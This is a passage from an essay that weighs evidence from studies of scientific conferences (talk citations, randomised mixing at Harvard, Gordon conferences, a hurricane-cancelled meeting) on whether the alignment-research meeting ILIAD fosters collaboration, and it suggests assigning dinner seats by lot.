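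Later reviews of Wentworth's essay on LessWrong were just as divided. One reviewer gave it −4 points, partly because most of it read like a complaint that other researchers had different tastes. This reviewer thought much of the supposed streetlighting was a sensible preference for solvable problems, and wrote that "ILIAD people are split" over the essay. Another reviewer called it "armchair psychologizing". A third gave it +4 and found the account of flinching insightful, but disagreed that researchers always have to confront the big problem directly. This reviewer thought people with well-developed taste could do great alignment work by following their curiosity.

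## What studies of scientific meetings show

Demski and Garrabrant might have had their useful conversation without a conference, and no participant's account can show whether they would have. Testing this would require comparing people who had a given encounter with similar people who did not. Nobody appears to have done this for ILIAD, but researchers have done it for other scientific meetings, mostly in computer science and biomedicine.

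### Talks people did not plan to hear

*Intentional and serendipitous diffusion of ideas* (Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues, 2022) measures whether hearing a talk makes people more likely to cite the paper being presented. The data come from Confer, an app that people at 25 computer science conferences between 2013 and 2020 used to mark papers that interested them and get a personal timetable. The analysis covers 2,481 users, who marked papers 83,726 times.

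It would be misleading to compare the talks people attended with the talks they skipped. People go to talks that bear on their work, and they would often cite those papers anyway. The researchers used timetable clashes instead:

1. Suppose Ana and Ben both mark paper A. Ana has also marked paper B, whose author is speaking in another room at the same time. Ben has marked nothing else for that slot.
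2. Ben is free to hear A. Ana can hear A or B but not both, so on average she has half a chance of hearing each.
3. Both can read A online whenever they like, so the clash affects only their chance of hearing the talk.
4. If people in Ben's position later cite A more often than people in Ana's, the talk probably made the difference.

The statistical model also allowed for some papers being more popular with everyone and for some people citing more than others.

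To measure serendipity, the researchers looked at papers that a person had not marked but that were in the same session as one they had marked. A session contains several talks of about 15 minutes each, and walking out between them is awkward. Someone who came for one talk therefore probably heard others, and someone who couldn't come because of a scheduling conflict missed those too.

When people had no chance to hear the talk on a paper they had marked, they cited the paper within two years 2.4% of the time. A full chance to hear the talk raised that rate by 1.5 percentage points (standard error 0.3). For unmarked papers, the rate rose from 0.4% to 0.9% (standard error 0.1 points). Unmarked papers accounted for about 30% of the extra citations. The estimates imply about 1,345 extra citations in total, or roughly one for every two users.

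People who badly want to hear a talk might unmark others scheduled at the same time, and the app would then show no clash. To check for this, Teplitskiy and colleagues dropped all the cases without a clash, and both estimates roughly tripled. They suggested this was because younger researchers mark more papers and gain more from talks. That is possible, but such a large change also makes the size of the effect less certain than the standard errors imply. The study had no record of who attended which talk. Some people who were free to attend must have stayed away, so hearing a talk probably has a larger effect than being free to hear it.

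Almost all the serendipity came from papers close to the person's own earlier work, as judged by software that compares titles and abstracts. The chance to hear the talk raised the citation rate by 1.9 points for the closest quarter of unmarked papers, but had an effect indistinguishable from zero for the more distant half. The researchers concluded that events designed to mix disciplines would probably have very limited success.

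This is discouraging for a meeting that brings together geometers and decision theorists. But the software may rate two papers as distant when they use the same mathematics under different names, and ILIAD's founder suspected that the field was full of such overlaps. Citation counts also give a passing reference the same weight as a reference to an idea that changed someone's research. Teplitskiy and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers described distant ideas as particularly influential.

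The unconference format may weaken this kind of serendipity, which depends on people staying in their seats. Under Owen's Law of Two Feet they should leave, and a session on a single topic often has no second talk to overhear. But being in the room may matter more at an unconference, because many sessions are about ideas that nobody has written up, whereas the computer scientists could read every paper online. The researchers thought their results gave some support to building conferences around talks instead of informal networking, but they measured only the talks, so the results do not contradict Owen's view that the coffee breaks were the useful part.

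Some evidence also comes from mathematicians, who are more like ILIAD's participants. Head, Li and Minondo, whose work Teplitskiy and colleagues discuss, found that after 2004 distance no longer predicted which mathematicians cited each other, once they controlled for personal ties. Mathematicians were also more likely to cite people who had attended the same conference, especially the same session. Theorists can apparently follow work from far away, but knowing the people helps, and meetings are one way to get to know them.

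Physical layout can also affect what scientists come across. *Serendipity in Science* (2023) studied libraries that moved some journals to different shelves when the cataloguing rules changed. After a journal moved, scientists became less likely to cite the journals that had been shelved next to it. A wall of session titles might work similarly, since people looking for one session read the titles around it.

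### Ninety minutes in the same room

Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017), in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, randomised who met. In early 2012, researchers at Harvard and its hospitals who wanted a $50,000 grant for work on medical imaging had to attend one of three evening events. The organisers randomly divided each evening's participants among four rooms of roughly 30 to 40 people. Everyone had a poster that stated their question, why it mattered and what they needed. Half the people in each room stood by their posters for 45 minutes while the others walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards, participants received a booklet with everyone's poster and contact details, and they had until early March to apply with whomever they liked.

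Sharing a room raised a pair's chance of applying together by 75%, but only from 0.16% to 0.28%. Of the 52 pairs who applied together, 19 had shared a room. If sharing a room had no effect, the number would have been about 11, so the finding depends on about eight extra pairs among 402 people. The estimated increase is 0.12 percentage points with a standard error of 0.07, which gives a 95% interval from just below zero to about 0.26. Boudreau and colleagues report an interval of 4% to 112% for the relative increase, which excludes zero. This is hard to reconcile with their basic result, which is significant only at the 10% level.

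The percentages they give for each group imply roughly these numbers of pairs who applied together:

| | Shared a room | In different rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Same clinical area | 11 of 820 (1 in 75) | 9 of 2,400 (1 in 260) |
| Different clinical areas | 8 of 5,900 (1 in 730) | 24 of 17,600 (1 in 730) |
| All pairs | 19 of 6,700 (1 in 350) | 33 of 20,000 (1 in 600) |

Sharing a room produced extra pairs only among people in the same clinical area, such as neurology or oncology. The researchers checked seven characteristics of pairs and found a significant difference only for this one, so chance may have exaggerated the difference. But it fits the findings on conference talks, where people mostly picked up ideas close to their own.

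Conditions at Harvard favoured new teams because a grant deadline gave people a reason to team up within weeks and they worked close enough to meet again easily. ILIAD's participants spend five days together instead of 90 minutes, but they scatter afterwards. If the chance of collaborating rose by the same 0.12 percentage points for each of the 7,140 possible pairs at a meeting of 120 people, there would be eight or nine extra collaborations, though given the uncertainty in the Harvard estimate, the number could be anywhere from zero to about 18. Even among people who shared a room at Harvard, only one pair in 350 applied together, so the invented figure of one valuable collaborator in 40 seems high, although a person can be valuable without becoming a co-applicant.

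Having already written a paper together raised a pair's chance of applying together by about 12 percentage points, roughly a hundred times the effect of sharing a room. Reviewers gave similar scores to applications from pairs who had and had not shared a room. Boudreau and colleagues noted that mixing events take time away from other work, and they took no position on whether the events make scientists more productive.

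Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, followed the same participants' publications for six years. Because the study draws on the same experiment, it does not independently confirm the first result. During the event, participants had worn badges that recorded when two people stood face to face within a metre of each other, and the badges worked for 306 participants. People choose whom they talk to, so the researchers used the random room assignments to separate the effect of a conversation from the effect of already having something in common.

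Pairs who talked and had some interests in common went on to write 1.2 more papers together, while pairs from the same field wrote about one fewer. Conversation also roughly doubled the number of research topics that people took up from each other when their interests overlapped moderately, but it made little difference when they had almost nothing or almost everything in common.

This is more encouraging for ILIAD, where people share an interest in alignment but come from different branches of mathematics. But the figure for joint papers is uncertain. *Engineering Serendipity* (2019), an earlier draft of the study by Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, found that similarity had no direct effect on how many papers a pair wrote together. An average of 1.2 extra papers is also surprisingly high, given how few pairs applied for a grant together after the event.

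People from the same field who had talked also cited each other less than other pairs did. Lane and colleagues see this as a sign of competition. If they are right, citation counts can miss some of what people learn at meetings, because a scientist may use a rival's idea without giving credit.

### A week away, and a cancelled meeting

The Gordon Research Conferences, a long-running series in the natural sciences, resemble ILIAD more closely in size and setting. Each usually brings 80 to 150 people, selected by application, to a remote site for a week. Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, studied 15 of these conferences in biology from 1992 to 1995. They compared the publications of 1,254 attendees with those of 2,016 similar researchers who had not attended, over the five years before and after.

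Attending raised collaboration with other attendees by 9.4% among people who had never written with anyone there, and by 19.5% among people who had. Chai and Freeman added one to each yearly count before taking logarithms, so for someone starting from zero, 9.4% is roughly a tenth of a joint paper a year. Attendees' total collaborations, including those with people who did not attend, rose by only 2.1%, which was not statistically significant. The conferences may have changed whom people worked with more than how much they collaborated. If so, some new partnerships took time from old ones, which reduced attendees' focus.

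These percentages depend heavily on the method. People who apply to a conference may already be looking for collaborators, so Chai and Freeman replaced actual attendance with attendance predicted from career stage, distance to the venue and similarity to the typical attendee. This removes the bias only if those three factors affect later collaboration solely through attendance. But they also found that, among attendees, juniors were 64% more likely than seniors to form collaborations, and people who lived nearer formed more of them. Without the correction, the estimated increase for people with no earlier ties was more than tenfold instead of 9.4%. When they analysed everyone together, collaboration between attendees fell slightly, but not significantly.

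A Gordon conference has one topic and no parallel sessions, so everyone hears the same talks and can discuss them in the free afternoons. This makes it more like the Agent Foundations meeting at Carnegie Mellon than like ILIAD. Biologists also usually publish in teams, while theorists often write alone. A count of joint papers would have missed the effect of Garrabrant's conversation with Demski, because Demski was the sole author of the resulting paper.

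In 2012 the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting because of Hurricane Isaac, after people had already planned to go. This allowed a better way around the problem of who chooses to attend. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin, 2018) used data on 17,467 academics to compare the change in collaboration among those who should have met with the change in an unaffected group. The cancellation made people 16% less likely to write an article with another would-be attendee. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* reports that the researchers expected 624 joint papers and found 548. The loss was greatest among people at distant institutions who did closely related research.

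That describes many alignment theorists, who are spread over several countries and have few colleagues nearby. But the political scientists' meeting was many times larger than ILIAD and had a conventional programme. The cancellation also removed the talks, dinners and corridor conversations together, so the result cannot show which of them led to the papers.

ILIAD may benefit from meeting every year. *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows*, a study of scientists who served together on grant panels at the US National Institutes of Health, found that meeting led them to cite each other more for up to ten years. The effect grew with the number of times they met. Judging proposals on a panel is a more focused task than most conferences offer, but the result suggests that there is value in having some participants return.

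### Assigned groups and free choice

At Scialog, a series of meetings for early-career scientists in the United States and Canada, the organisers assign people to small discussion groups. Research Corporation for Science Advancement's *2021 Scialog CMC Conference Booklet* (2021) states that the purpose is to start new collaborations on "blue-sky ideas".

Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues found in *Catalyzing collaborations* (2021) that these prescribed interactions helped determine who later formed teams. Their mathematical model, in which people's memory of an interaction continues to affect them after it ends, reproduced the collaborations better than seven alternatives. Three of the six researchers worked for Research Corporation, which runs the meetings. Scialog's participants also come specifically to find partners for new projects, whereas someone may go to ILIAD to learn a theory or get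 comments on a proof.

Scialog and the Harvard experiment both suggest that organisers can start collaborations by deciding who meets. The Harvard experiment did not test whether assignment produces more teams than free choice, because the organisers assigned everyone to a room. Participants know their own interests better than organisers do, which should help them find people whose work usefully overlaps with theirs. But they may spend the week with people they already know, which random assignment prevents.

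ILIAD could leave its sessions open and assign seats at dinner by lot. A few years later, the organisers could check whether people who had sat together were more likely to have worked together. One summer would not provide enough data, since the Harvard experiment had almost 27,000 pairs and could barely detect a 75% increase, and a single ILIAD has about a quarter as many pairs. The organisers would have to combine several years of data or count something more common than a joint paper, such as whether two people were still in touch six months later.
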